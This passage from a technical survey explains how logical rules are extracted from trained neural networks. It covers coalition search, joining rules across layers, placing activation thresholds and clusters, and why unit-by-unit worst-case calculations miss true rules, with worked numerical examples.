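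Mayer-Eichberger is more critical, writing that the algorithm loses both properties on arbitrary networks. That is correct if one applies the ordering directly to a network like the one above, but it does not fit the version with subnetworks, which d'Avila Garcez and colleagues say they prove is sound. In *Knowledge Extraction from Trained Networks*, d'Avila Garcez, Broda and Gabbay (2002) again present the method as sound, and add that it captures nonmonotonic rules, under which a new fact can cancel an earlier conclusion. For example, a rule may apply "unless B is known to be true".

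The extraction system was tested on traditional examples and real-world problems, and its rules can reportedly reach "a very high fidelity" to the network. This is encouraging evidence that the gaps are small in practice, but it is weaker evidence of completeness than it may seem. If uncovered inputs default to "false" and most outputs are false, the rules can miss a substantial share of the true outputs and still agree with the network on almost all inputs.

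Odense expects errors in the rules for one layer of a deep network to pass upwards and compound, possibly causing a dramatic drop in overall fidelity. If the rules are sound, no false conclusions pass upwards, but gaps where the rules reach no conclusion still do.

### Finding the coalitions of one unit

Bader and colleagues need only a unit's minimal coalitions to describe it. A coalition is minimal if it guarantees that the unit is on, but no longer does so if any member is removed. These coalitions are the unit's lowest true vectors.

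The search starts from the empty set and adds units in order of weight, largest first. Two pruning rules shorten it. When a set is a coalition, the search skips every larger set that contains it, since those are coalitions too but not minimal. When neither a set nor any of its extensions is a coalition, the search skips the sets that replace the last unit added with one of smaller weight, because their guaranteed sums can only be lower.

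For G the order is F, E, D, C, and the search visits nine of the 16 sets:

| Units required to be on | Guaranteed sum | Result (threshold 4) |
|---|---|---|
| none | −11 | too low |
| F | −1 | too low |
| F, E | 5 | minimal coalition |
| F, D | 3 | too low |
| F, D, C | 5 | minimal coalition |
| F, C | 1 | too low |
| E | −5 | too low |
| E, D | −1 | too low |
| E, D, C | 1 | too low, search ends |

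After finding {F, E}, the search skips the three larger sets that contain both units. The search ends at the last row because C, D and E are all the units except F, and if they cannot turn G on together, no smaller set without F can either.

A sharper search would have stopped two rows earlier. When the search reaches E alone, the guaranteed sum is −5, and adding D and C can raise it by at most 6, which is not enough. Bader and colleagues' improved variant, coop2, uses a check of this sort. It stores the sum that a set must already have for its branch to be worth entering, and it also tries to recognise equivalent branches.

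Bader and colleagues compare their search with an older algorithm, COMBO, which sorts each level of the tree by guaranteed sum. COMBO has to build a level before sorting it, so it may construct exponentially many sets that it then discards. Their algorithm builds the tree only as far as it searches.

Both pruning rules also work with activation levels, where an active unit counts as A_min instead of 1. Requiring one more unit with weight w then raises the guaranteed sum by (1 + A_min)w instead of 2w. Each added unit still raises the sum, and units with larger weights still raise it more, so the same search finds every rule that can be proved from the bound.

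### Replacing hidden units with inputs

The coalitions of G say when it is on in terms of hidden units: E and F, or C, D and F. To get rules about A and B, Bader and colleagues replace each hidden unit with its own coalitions. C is on if A or B is true. D is on if A is false and B is true. E is on if A is true and B is false. F is always on, because its weighted inputs never fall below −3 and its threshold is −4. Substituting these gives

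$$G = (A \wedge \neg B) \;\vee\; \big((A \vee B) \wedge \neg A \wedge B\big) = (A \wedge \neg B) \vee (\neg A \wedge B)$$

where ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". This is exactly what the network computes. With more layers the replacement continues downwards until only inputs remain, and it always ends because the network has no cycles. The order of the replacements makes no difference to the result, although a good order can save work.

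The network has a second output unit, H, with a weight of −3 from D, a weight of 2 from F and a threshold of −2. Its minimal coalitions are "D is off" and "F is on". The first needs something new, a rule for when D is off. Bader and colleagues call a set of conditions that guarantees this an opposition, and they find oppositions with the mirror image of the same search, using the highest possible sum instead of the lowest. D is off if A is true, since the sum is then at most −2 + 1 = −1, and it is off if B is false, since the sum is then at most 2 − 1 = 1. Both are below D's threshold of 2. (H turns out to be on for every input anyway, because F is always on.)

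For threshold units, "off" is the opposite of "on", so in principle the oppositions follow logically from the coalitions. D is on when A is false and B is true, so it is off when A is true or B is false. But Mayer-Eichberger found no easy way to derive one set from the other in general, and he runs a separate search.

With activation levels, soundness requires a separate search for the conditions that make a unit inactive, because failing to prove that a unit is active does not prove that it is inactive. Suppose that the output o of Network 1 feeds a further unit through a negative weight, and this further unit therefore needs o to be inactive. At A_min = 0.5, the only rule for an active o requires A, B and C all to be true. If the extraction treated every other case as inactive, it would conclude that o is inactive when A and B are true and C is false, but the real activation in that case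 is tanh(1.20) = 0.83, well inside the active range. The upper bound guarantees that o is inactive only when B is false or when A and C are both false.

Mayer-Eichberger works through a larger join on his network with three inputs, p, q and r. One output is on unless all three inputs agree, and it has two minimal coalitions of hidden units. Replacing these units with their conditions on the inputs gives four rules: "p and not r", "q and not r", "r and not p" and "r and not q". Full exploration gave six longer rules, so the join has already done some of the simplifying. The other two outputs also have coalitions of hidden units, but after substitution each one requires r to be both true and false. The join discards these contradictory conditions and leaves no rules, which is correct because no input turns these outputs on.

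Three rules are enough to replace the four: "p and not q", "q and not r" and "r and not p". Subsumption cannot reduce the four to three, and none of the four is redundant, since dropping any one leaves an input uncovered. Swapping the two variables in each of the three rules gives a second list of the same length. Lehmann and colleagues prove that a function can have several shortest lists when rules may contain negation, but only one when they may not.

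A greedy algorithm can build the list by adding, at each step, the rule that accounts for the most remaining true outputs. On one function of four variables, it produced five or six rules, depending on how it broke ties. An exhaustive search can find the shortest list, but it takes much longer. These choices affect only whether a person can read the result, not whether the rules are sound or complete.

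### The cost of searching and joining

Bader and colleagues tested their search on randomly generated units with up to about 20 inputs. They counted sets visited rather than running time because their program was preliminary. The search visited a small fraction of the tree, but the number of visits and the number of minimal coalitions both still seemed to grow exponentially. For coop2, the search seemed to settle at around four visits per coalition, so the number of visits grows mainly because there are more coalitions to list.

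No search can do anything about that if it has to write out every coalition. With n equal weights and a threshold of 0, any half of the inputs is a minimal coalition, which makes

$$\binom{n}{\lceil n/2 \rceil}$$

of them. For ten inputs this is 252, and for 20 it is 184,756. All of them together mean only "at least 10 of the 20 are on", so a richer rule language can avoid the explosion in this case.

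*Extracting Boolean and Probabilistic Rules from Trained Neural Networks* (Liu, Melkman and Akutsu, 2020) uses such a language for threshold units. The algorithm first makes all the weights positive by replacing negatively weighted inputs with their negations. It then considers the input with the largest weight. If this input can turn the unit on by itself, the rule begins "this input, or ...". If the unit cannot turn on without it, the rule begins "this input, and ...". The algorithm then moves on to the next input.

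This works well for G, which cannot turn on without F. Once F is on, E is sufficient, and without E both D and C are necessary. The rule for G is therefore "F, and either E or both D and C", and finding it requires no search through sets.

If neither question settles the matter, the algorithm checks whether the unit has the form "at least k of n". Both checks take polynomial time. If the unit fits neither pattern, the algorithm splits the problem into two cases, one with the largest input on and one with it off, and repeats the process on each. This can still take exponential time.

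An input with a small weight can stop the algorithm from recognising a simple rule. Liu, Melkman and Akutsu give the example of a unit with inputs of 0 or 1, weights 12, 11, 11, 10, 10, 10 and 1, and a threshold of 29. It computes "at least 3 of the first 6", since any three of the first six weights sum to at least 30, and any two sum to less than 29 even with the seventh added. The seventh input never affects the output, but the algorithm's check includes it and therefore fails. The algorithm then prints a formula several lines long instead of the short rule.

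Mayer-Eichberger shows that, for a fixed number of layers, the number of joining operations is polynomial in the number of units and the size of the coalition sets. But each operation can lengthen the list it works on. If an output requires ten hidden units to be on, and each has three minimal coalitions, multiplying out gives up to 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations before any simplification.

This growth comes partly from the problem itself. Liu, Melkman and Akutsu prove that, for a network with a single hidden layer, it is NP-hard to decide whether any input turns the output on, so no known method can do it quickly in every case. Their proof starts from 3SAT, a standard problem that asks whether a list of conditions can all hold at once, where each condition is an "or" of at most three variables or negated variables. Each hidden threshold unit represents one condition, and the output turns on only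 when all the hidden units are on. Rules for each hidden unit are trivial to extract because it has at most three minimal coalitions, so all the difficulty comes from joining the rules across layers.

The same question is easy for a regular network, because it takes only one run with every input set to its favourable value. If the output is false in that run, it is false for every other combination of inputs. The hard 3SAT networks are non-regular, because a variable that appears unnegated in one condition and negated in another pushes the output in both directions.

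Liu, Melkman and Akutsu suggest limiting the length of the joined formulas, or replacing exact rules with the probability that the output is true when certain inputs are on. These probabilities are concise, but a probability below 1 does not guarantee that the output is true.

The exact join can work very well on small problems. Bader and colleagues tried it on the three Monk's problems, a benchmark in which networks classify robots by six attributes such as head shape and jacket colour. Their networks had 17 inputs, one for each attribute value, and one or two hidden units. They trained on all the available examples and doubled the weights as described earlier. They also used the fact that a robot has only one value for each attribute to reach the final rules. The extraction returned four rules for the first problem, 15 for the second and two for the third, all matching the task definitions.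 The second problem asks whether exactly two of the six attributes take their first value. There are 15 ways to choose two attributes from six, so the 15 rules are correct but laborious. The experiment is a fair test of whether the rules are readable, but with so few hidden units it is a very mild test of how much computation joining requires.

### Why threshold units lose nothing

Bader and colleagues state that their method is sound and complete for any acyclic network of threshold units. Completeness is the more surprising claim, because d'Avila Garcez and colleagues had to give it up when they split networks into parts.

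For threshold units, the search covers every case in which the unit turns on, because the unit's inputs are exactly −1 or 1. Suppose for simplicity that the weights are positive, and let K be the set of incoming units that are on for some input vector that turns the unit on. The guaranteed sum for K counts the members of K as 1 and all the others as −1. Those are their actual values, so the guaranteed sum equals the real sum, and K is a coalition that contains a minimal one. The same is true of oppositions, so each replacement in the join swaps a condition for an exact equivalent, and the rules remain complete when expressed in terms of the network's inputs.

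The network with output G is non-regular, yet the method recovers its behaviour exactly even after splitting it into single units. Therefore, neither splitting a network nor its non-regularity causes the loss of completeness.

If n₁ and n₂ in Network 1 become threshold units that output 1 when their sums are at least 0 and −1 otherwise, and the weights and biases stay the same, the output is true for the same three inputs as before. With only n₁ required to be on, the guaranteed sum at the output is now 2 − 2 + 1.2 = 1.2. This is above 0.549, so n₁ is a coalition by itself, and so is n₂. Replacing n₁ and n₂ with their own conditions gives "if A and B are true, o is true" and "if B and C are true, o is true", the two rules that direct queries found.

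With tanh units, the same split and search found neither of these rules, because "active" then guarantees an activation of only 0.5 instead of exactly 1.

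## Choosing where the levels lie

The activity threshold of 0.5 in the examples so far was arbitrary. Any other threshold would also have given sound rules, but the threshold determines how many of the true rules the calculation can prove. Many published methods for placing levels instead use a level to represent a typical activation. With those methods, a badly placed level can also produce false rules.

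### Thresholds from the weights

Early methods that searched a unit's weights mostly fixed their thresholds in advance. *Reconstruction of Boolean Functions from Deep Neural Networks* (González, 2017) describes two such methods. KT, an algorithm from 1991, counts a unit as active above one constant and inactive below another. Tsukimoto's method, published in 2000, counts a logistic unit as active above 0.5, though Tsukimoto conceded that a more detailed description of the network would need a different threshold for each unit.

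The weights can supply such thresholds. Take a rule that requires the units in K to be active and leaves those in F free, and let all the weights be positive. Solving the worst-case inequality for the threshold gives

$$A_{\min} \;\ge\; \frac{\operatorname{atanh}(T) - b + \sum_{i \in F} w_i}{\sum_{i \in K} w_i}$$

If the right-hand side is 1 or more, no value of A_min can make the rule provable. Bader and colleagues' unit with weights 1, 2, 3 and 5 and a threshold of 4 has two minimal coalitions that fail at A_min = 0.5. Each has a total weight of 8 and leaves a weight of 3 free, so the formula gives (0.549 + 4 + 3) / 8 = 0.944. Raising A_min to 0.944 makes both coalitions provable.

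A higher threshold makes rules harder to prove one layer down. To count as active, each of the incoming units now needs a sum of about 1.77 instead of 0.549. A single threshold for the whole network can even make the problem unsolvable. In this example the unit would itself have to reach A_min, which requires

$$8A_{\min} - 3 \;\ge\; 4 + \operatorname{atanh}(A_{\min})$$

No value of A_min satisfies this, and the best one falls short by 1.2. Separate thresholds for each layer avoid the conflict.

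A threshold can also lie outside a unit's activation range. The activation of the first hidden unit of Network 2 never exceeds 0.537, so with a threshold of 0.6 the unit would never be active. Any rule that required it to be active would be sound but would cover no inputs.

*Bern2Edge* (2026) takes its boundaries from the parameters in another way. Each unit's activation function is a polynomial learned in training, so it can fall as well as rise. The method finds the turning points and treats each stretch between them as one level. Within a stretch the function only rises or only falls, so its extreme values lie at the two ends, which makes worst-case values easy to calculate. *Bern2Edge* does not calculate them, but chooses its final rules by purity and coverage, so the rules are unproven.

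Thresholds can be computed from the weights without any data, but then they don't depend on where the activations lie. A threshold of 0.944 could easily fall in the middle of a dense group of activations, with the activations for half the relevant inputs just below it.

### Clustering activations: the RX algorithm

Lu, Setiono and Liu (1995), in *NeuroRule*, took their levels from the activations that the training examples produced. NeuroRule was a system for finding classification rules in databases. It trained a network with one hidden layer of tanh units, pruned as many connections as it could, and extracted rules with an algorithm called RX:

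1. Choose a tolerance ε between 0 and 1. For each hidden unit, the activation for the first training example starts the first cluster.
2. Go through the other examples in turn. If an activation is within ε of the nearest cluster's starting value, add it to that cluster. Otherwise it starts a new one.
3. Replace each starting value with the average of its cluster.
4. Run the network on the training examples with every hidden activation replaced by its cluster's average. If the accuracy is too low, reduce ε and start again.
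5. Calculate the output for every combination of averages, and write rules that predict the output from them.
6. Find which inputs lead to the averages in those rules, and substitute.

With ε = 0.6, a cluster can extend 0.6 to either side of its starting value and so cover more than half the range of tanh. The clusters also depend on the order of the examples, because the first activation in each one becomes its starting value.

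The main worked example used 1,000 artificial records of people with nine attributes, such as age and salary. A person belonged to Group A if they were under 40 and earned 50,000 to 100,000, were 40 to 59 and earned 75,000 to 125,000, or were 60 or over and earned 25,000 to 75,000. Everyone else was in Group B. Lu and colleagues coded the attributes as 86 binary inputs and started with four hidden units. Pruning left three hidden units and 17 connections, and the network was still right on 96.3% of the training records. With ε = 0.6, RX found these clusters:

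| Hidden unit | Inputs left after pruning | Cluster averages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | −1, 0, 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0, 1 |
| 3 | 5 | −1, 0.24, 1 |

That makes 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 combinations, of which five give Group A. Three rules describe these five: "unit 2 is at 0 and unit 3 at −1", "unit 1 is at −1, unit 2 at 1 and unit 3 at −1", and "unit 1 is at −1, unit 2 at 0 and unit 3 at 0.24". Lu and colleagues then replaced the conditions on hidden units with conditions on the inputs and discarded a rule that no possible age satisfies, which left four rules for Group A and a default of Group B. The four rules match the original definition exactly, given that in these data only people who earn less than 75,000 receive a commission. C4.5, a standard program for learning decision trees, needed 18 rules for the same task.

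RX did less well on other tasks. On a harder definition of Group A, it extracted five rules. When Lu and colleagues tested them on 10,000 new records, two were always right and the other three were right 78.3%, 89.4% and 92.3% of the time. On test data, the pruned networks were more accurate than C4.5 for three of the eight definitions reported, less accurate for four and equally accurate for one. These results were respectable for 1995, but they measure accuracy rather than fidelity to the network.

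Later versions changed how the clusters form. In *A New Data Mining Scheme Using Artificial Neural Networks*, Kamruzzaman and Sarkar (2011) round each activation to two decimals, which leaves at most 201 values. They then merge neighbouring values, closest first, as long as no two examples from different classes become indistinguishable. On a diabetes dataset this left the levels −0.968, 0.004 and 0.976. Avoiding such conflicts in the data does not limit how much the output's weighted sum can change, and one hidden unit of that network had an output weight of −31.06, so an activation 0.1 away from its level would change the sum by 3.1.

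Some hidden units keep too many inputs for the last step of RX. Setiono (1997), in *Extracting Rules from Neural Networks by Pruning and Hidden-Unit Splitting*, replaces such a unit with several output units, one for each of its discrete activation values. He then adds a new hidden layer between them and the inputs, trains and prunes this subnetwork, and repeats the process until every unit has few inputs. The resulting rules can be compact and accurate, but they describe the newly trained subnetwork, which may differ from the original unit on some inputs.

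### Cluster centres and ranges

A cluster's average, or centre, represents the activations seen in training. The accuracy check in RX shows that replacing activations with centres does little harm on the training examples, but it doesn't cover unseen inputs, whose activations may be some way from the nearest centre. A range with worst-case values covers every activation inside it, including those no training example produced.

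NeuroRule's example shows the difference. The outputs that Lu and colleagues print for the 18 combinations imply weights of roughly −4.2, −7.9 and −6.3 from the three hidden units to the output for Group A. The network chooses Group A when the weighted sum is positive. If the units are at 1, 0 and −1, the sum is −4.2 + 6.3 = 2.1, and the printed output is 0.89. If a new record puts the third unit at −0.5 instead, its nearest centre is still −1, so the rules still predict Group A. But the sum is now −4.2 + 3.15 = −1.05 and the output is about 0.26, so the network chooses Group B.

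The obvious repair is to turn the clusters into ranges by cutting halfway between neighbouring centres. The lowest level of unit 3 then runs from −1 to −0.38, and its middle level from −0.38 to 0.62. Every activation has a level, but the ranges are so wide that none of the three rules is provable any more:

| Rule for Group A | Sum at the centres | Guaranteed sum, halfway cuts | Guaranteed sum, tighter ranges |
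|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 2 at 0, unit 3 at −1 | 2.1 or more | −5.8 | 0.8 |
| Unit 1 at −1, unit 2 at 1, unit 3 at −1 | 2.6 | −3.4 | 0.5 |
| Unit 1 at −1, unit 2 at 0, unit 3 at 0.24 | 2.7 | −5.8 | 0.2 |

With the halfway cuts, only one of the five combinations that gave Group A still does. It has all three units in their lowest level, and its guaranteed sum is about 0.5.

The last column uses narrower levels. For units 1 and 3, "at −1" means at most −0.8. For unit 3, "at 0.24" means at most 0.5, and this middle level needs no lower limit here because unit 3's weight is negative. Unit 2 is at 0 only when both its inputs are off, and its activation is then exactly 0 because pruning left it no bias. With these levels, all three rules are provable.

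The drawback is that a record may get no rule if it depends on an activation outside the levels these rules use, such as −0.7 for unit 1. For this network, it would be easy to find out how often that happens. The three units have four, two and five binary inputs left, so 52 calculations (16 + 4 + 32) would list every possible activation. Each level could then run from the lowest to the highest activation in its group, and no input would fall between levels.

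Without such a list, each cluster's range can still run from the lowest to the highest activation observed in it. Rules with these ranges are sound as long as the calculation uses the worst-case ends and the unit's activation is proven, from the layer below, to be in the range. An unseen activation may fall between ranges, but the rules remain sound because none of them applies there.

### Splits by information gain

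Clustering ignores what the activations are for. Two activations far apart may lead to the same output, and two close together to different ones. Decision-tree methods therefore cut a unit's range where the cut best separates the outputs. They measure the mixture of classes in a set of examples S by its entropy,

$$H(S) = -\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c$$

where $p_c$ is the share of examples in class c. The information gain of a cut is the entropy before it minus the average entropy of the two parts after it, weighted by their sizes.

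In *xDNN(ASP)*, Trieu and Son (2026) give a small example of a network that computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. One unit in its second hidden layer has activations of −0.441 and −0.372 for the two input pairs with a false output, and −0.231 and 0.521 for the two with a true output. Before any cut, half the input pairs have a true output, so the entropy is 1 bit. A cut between −0.372 and −0.231 separates the classes perfectly, which reduces the entropy to zero and gives a gain of 1 bit.

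The tree-building program, C5.0, puts the threshold at −0.372, the highest activation with a false output. Any threshold between there and −0.231 has the same gain, and the midpoint would leave a margin of 0.07 on each side. The choice is harmless for XOR because there are no other inputs. With continuous inputs, the slightest increase in that activation would change the rules' prediction, even if the network's output stayed the same.

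Applying trees to hidden layers is an older idea. As González describes it, CRED (2001) first builds a tree that predicts the output from the hidden activations on the training data. Each cut in that tree becomes a threshold, and CRED then builds further trees that predict from the inputs whether a unit is above or below it. Finally, it substitutes the rules from these trees into those from the first. A unit may have several thresholds or none, so CRED does no work on levels that don't appear in the output rules. DeepRED (2016) repeats the process for each layer of a deep network, but many runs on larger datasets failed for lack of time or memory, usually while merging the rules. *xDNN(ASP)* follows the same layer-by-layer plan and writes the result as a logic program, with a confidence for each output rule based on the training examples.

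Information gain evaluates one cut at a time, so it can miss inputs that are informative only in combination. For a function that is true when an odd number of its eight inputs are true, knowing any single input does not help predict the output, so every first cut has a gain of zero. González found that C4.5 stops immediately on this function when given the complete data.

#### Trading accuracy for simplicity

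Odense and d'Avila Garcez used information gain to extract rules from one layer at a time. To explain a hidden unit, they first split its range at the value that gives the highest information gain about the network's output labels, which defines when the unit counts as on. They then split each incoming unit's range at the value that gives the highest gain about whether that hidden unit is on. If the connecting weight is negative, they negate the condition on the incoming unit.

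The search covers "at least M of N" rules like those of Alexander and Mozer. It sorts the conditions by the size of their weights and, for every N and M, considers only the first N conditions. The number of candidates therefore grows with the square of the number of inputs instead of exponentially. The sorting is a heuristic and can miss the best rule when inputs are correlated.

Each candidate rule R receives a score, and the lowest score wins:

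$$L(R) = E(R) + \beta\, C(R), \qquad C(R) = \frac{\log\left(M\binom{N}{M}\right)}{\log\left(k\binom{n}{k}\right)}, \qquad k = \left\lceil\frac{n+1}{2}\right\rceil$$

E(R) is the average error defined earlier, and C(R) is the rule's complexity. An M-of-N rule written with only "and" and "or" becomes $\binom{N}{M}$ separate rules with M conditions each. The denominator scales this count relative to its largest possible value for n inputs. A larger β favours simpler rules.

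Their worked example is a unit in the first hidden layer of a network that classifies small greyscale pictures of clothing. The unit sees a patch of 5 × 5 pixels, so n is 25. Raising β gave three rules in turn:

| Rule | Conditions when written out | Complexity | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 13 | 6,435 | 0.49 | 0.025 |
| 3 of 4 | 12 | 0.14 | 0.043 |
| 1 of 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.13 |

The paper prints these errors as percentages, such as 0.025%, but they are probably fractions, which would make them 2.5%, 4.3% and 13%. The text also gives an error of 0.013% for the last layer of another network, while a table gives an accuracy of 98.7%, which is an error of 1.3%. If the errors are fractions, 3-of-4 is the best of the three rules for any β between about 0.05 and 0.63. It is a good trade-off because it has 12 conditions instead of 6,435 and adds less than two percentage points of error.

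The cut itself deserves less confidence. Odense and d'Avila Garcez chose this unit because its best cut had the highest information gain in the layer, but that gain was only 0.015. Knowing whether the unit is on therefore barely helps to predict the final label, even if a rule predicts the unit's state accurately.

#### Internal layers and the softmax layer

The main experiments used networks that recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Each had two convolutional layers, which apply the same weights to many patches of the image, then a layer of 128 units and a softmax layer, which gives a probability for each digit. Odense and d'Avila Garcez took each layer's inputs from the network itself, so errors from earlier layers could not accumulate.

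Most internal layers had no rules that were both simple and accurate. The 128-unit layer was the worst in the two networks trained end to end. Odense and d'Avila Garcez suspect that many of its inputs individually matter too little to enter a rule but together have a large effect. A worst-case calculation would have the same problem, because all these inputs would be free units. Rules for the tanh network could be much simpler, with little loss of accuracy, than rules for the network with ReLU units, which output zero for any negative sum. Odense and d'Avila Garcez attribute this to tanh pushing activations towards the ends of its range.

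The softmax layer was far easier. With β = 0.1, the rules for the MNIST network's outputs were 98.7% accurate at a complexity of only 0.06, and two networks for other image datasets gave similar results. This accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because a rule that always predicts "off" is already right about 90% of the time if the cut for each output separates its own digit from the other nine. No rule of any complexity was accurate for the softmax layer of a third MNIST network, whose earlier layers had been trained as an autoencoder (to reproduce their input), although the paper's abstract includes autoencoders among the successes.

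A further experiment shows that the average error is a poor guide to behaviour on unusual inputs. Odense and d'Avila Garcez altered 1,000 images so that the MNIST network misclassified all of them. With its last layer replaced by the most complex rules, the network classified 376 correctly. They see this as a hint that the rules are more robust. The result also means that the rules and the original network disagreed on at least 37.6% of these images, although the rules had been 99.6% accurate on ordinary test images.

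The cuts also make it hard to join rules across layers. Each target unit has its own cuts for the units below it, so the same unit may count as on above 0.1 in one rule and above 0.6 in another. Proving that the unit is above 0.1 does not satisfy the second rule. Odense and d'Avila Garcez note that a hierarchy of rules would need a single cut for each unit.

### Density and equal-count bins

In *Abstraction and Symbolic Execution of Deep Neural Networks*, Berthier, Alshareef and colleagues (2021) place their cuts without using the outputs. They first combine the units of a layer into a few features and collect each feature's values on the training data. Their main method estimates the density of these values, then cuts where the density crosses a chosen minimum and at clear dips above that minimum. They also try two simpler schemes, bins of equal width and bins that hold equal numbers of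 training examples. In both, an open-ended interval on each side catches values outside the range seen in training.

To monitor a network in use, Berthier and colleagues build a probability table of which intervals occur together. An input that produces a combination with probability zero counts as an outlier. They call this abstraction sound because every example in the dataset used to build the table has a probability above zero. This guarantee applies only to that dataset, not to the network's output on other inputs.

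Open-ended intervals also make worst-case values harder to bound. A tanh unit's top level stops at 1, but a ReLU unit's has no upper limit, so a ReLU unit with a negative weight could subtract any amount when it is in its top level. A finite bound then requires an upper limit on the unit's activation, which one can calculate from the permitted range of the inputs.

More recent work on interpreting hidden units often uses simple cuts of this kind. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) uses decision trees to describe units of a network trained on the board game Othello. Where a tree predicts a continuous activation, its "on" and "off" leaves are separated by Otsu's threshold, the cut that makes the values within the two groups vary least. *Bridging Neural Representations and Symbolic Semantics in Audio Classification* (2026) sets the cutoff for "on" at 60% of a unit's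 highest activation in the test data and the cutoff for "off" at 20%, leaving a band in between, and describes such cutoffs as heuristic.

To compare the schemes, suppose that a tanh unit has ten observed activations: −0.98, −0.97, −0.95, −0.93, −0.90, 0.20, 0.91, 0.94, 0.96 and 0.99. If its output weight is 2, the top level guarantees these contributions:

| Placement | Cuts | Guaranteed contribution of the top level |
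|---|---|---|
| Two equal-count bins, or Otsu's threshold (cut halfway across the gap) | −0.35 | −0.70 |
| Two bins of equal width | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| Three clusters, cut halfway between their edges | −0.35 and 0.555 | 1.11 |
| 20% and 60% of the maximum | 0.198 and 0.594 | 1.19 |
| Lower edge of the top group | 0.91 | 1.82 |

Equal-count bins do worst because a single activation of 0.20 shares a bin with four activations above 0.9. The unit can then be in its top level and still lower the output's sum. Cutting at the lower edge of those four more than fixes this, but an unseen activation of 0.90 would fall just below the top level. A density-based cut would be close to this edge if the density estimate does not smooth the data too much.

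### How much the position matters

González compared five ways of placing the cuts in networks with three hidden layers, trained to reproduce 20 Boolean functions. One let C4.5 choose the cuts freely. Another clustered the activations and allowed up to nine cuts per unit. The other three allowed only one cut per unit, placed between two clusters, at a point chosen for the whole layer together, or at zero.

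In networks that González left unchanged after training, the only statistically significant difference was that a single cut between two clusters gave less accurate rules than letting C4.5 choose the cuts freely. After she pruned the connections, any restriction on the cuts reduced accuracy, apparently because each remaining unit had to carry more information. When she also pushed the activations towards −1 and 1 before pruning, the placement of the cuts made no significant difference. Even a cut at zero then worked for most functions, though it failed completely on one because no cut at zero separated the examples.

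These experiments used every possible input, which is rare, so full accuracy in them amounts to a proof. In *Prophecy*, Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman (2025) show how well rules learned from data hold on inputs outside the training set. Their tool learns a decision tree from the activations of one layer and keeps only the branches on which every training example has the same label. Three rules they print for an MNIST network all had 100% precision on the training data, but on test data their precision was 100%, 94.66% and 80%.

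Prophecy can then try to prove a rule. It takes the training examples that satisfy the rule and finds the lowest and highest value of each input and each unit in the layer. These ranges form a box, and a solver searches it for an input with a different label. If the solver finds none, the rule holds throughout the box. If the solver finds one or runs out of time, Prophecy fixes the layer's activations at those of a single example, and if that fails too, it fixes the inputs as well. The last attempt always succeeds, but it proves only that one known example has its known label. Even a proof for the full box covers less than the original rule, because an unseen input can satisfy the rule's thresholds and still lie outside the box. Gopinath and colleagues are nevertheless right to use data to suggest where the levels might lie and a proof to establish what holds there.

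### A practical order

Units with only a few binary inputs should come first, because listing all their possible activations gives exact ranges that cover every input. For the remaining units, a plot of the activations on the available data shows whether there are gaps. If there are, clustering or a density estimate can locate them, and the cuts belong at the edges of the groups of activations.

The next step is to calculate the threshold each important rule needs from the weights of the layer above. If that threshold is slightly higher than the edge of a group, moving the cut up to it loses only the few activations in between. If a layer has too many units for this, information gain can identify the ones worth dividing into levels. Bins of equal width or equal count are a last resort for units whose activations are spread evenly and whose effect on the output is unclear.

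Once the cuts are set, every rule needs a new worst-case calculation, even if it made no errors on the data. Conclusions about the layer below must be proved for the same cuts that the rules for the layer above use in their conditions, so moving a cut means recalculating the affected rules for both layers.

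## Why true rules are missed

The method of d'Avila Garcez and colleagues is incomplete because a level carries less information about a hidden unit than the unit's activation does. Guillame-Bert attributes the incompleteness to the splitting of the network, but threshold networks lose nothing when they are split.

Network 1 is small enough to account for the loss exactly. Direct queries find two rules for a true output, "if A and B are true, o is true" and "if B and C are true, o is true". At an activity threshold of 0.5, the unit-by-unit calculation finds neither. Take the input where A and B are true and C is false. The output's real sum is 1.2, but the calculation guarantees only 0.2, and it needs 0.549. The missing 1.0 has three parts:

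| The calculation assumes | In fact | Lost from the sum |
|---|---|---|
| n₁ may be as low as 0.5 | n₁ is 0.762 | 0.523 |
| n₂ may be as low as −1 | No input takes n₂ below −0.995 | 0.010 |
| n₂ may be as low as −0.995 even when n₁ is active | n₂ is then at least −0.762 | 0.467 |

Recovering 0.349 would be enough to prove the rule, so correcting either of the two large items would do.

### Slack within a level

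When A and B are true, n₁ is tanh(1), or about 0.762, but the calculation uses 0.5, the minimum that "active" guarantees. If the hidden threshold is t, an active n₁ and a free n₂ guarantee a sum of at least 2t − 2 + 1.2, which reaches 0.549 when t is about 0.675. The threshold must also stay below 0.762 for n₁ to count as active. Any hidden threshold from about 0.675 to 0.761 therefore recovers both rules, with the output threshold still at 0.5.

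Here is the coverage at four thresholds, where "inactive" means at most −t:

| Hidden threshold t | True outputs covered | False outputs covered |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 5 |
| 0.5 | 1 of 3 | 5 of 5 |
| 0.7 | 3 of 3 | 5 of 5 |
| 0.8 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 5 |

At a threshold of 0.1, the levels guarantee so little that the output's sum could reach 0.8 even with both hidden units inactive, which would make the output true. At a threshold of 0.8, no rule makes either hidden unit active, because this requires a sum of 1.099 and neither unit's sum ever exceeds 1.

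The window between 0.675 and 0.761 is narrow, and some networks have no such window. If the output's bias is 1.0 instead of 1.2, the network still gives the same true and false outputs, but no hidden threshold recovers the two rules. Even with n₁'s exact activation, the guaranteed sum would be 1.523 − 2 + 1.0 = 0.523, slightly below the required 0.549.

### Lost dependence between units

The worst-case calculation chooses the least favourable value for each unit separately, so it can combine values that no input produces together. In Network 1 it pairs an active n₁ with an n₂ of −1. But n₁ is active only if A and B are both true, and B also feeds n₂. With B true, n₂ is tanh(C), which is at least −0.762. Using this fact, and leaving the hidden threshold at 0.5, the guarantee becomes

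$$2(0.5) + 2(-0.762) + 1.2 \approx 0.68$$

which proves the missing rule. In the version with a bias of 1.0, the same correction gives only 0.48. There the calculation needs both the dependence and a hidden threshold of at least 0.54.

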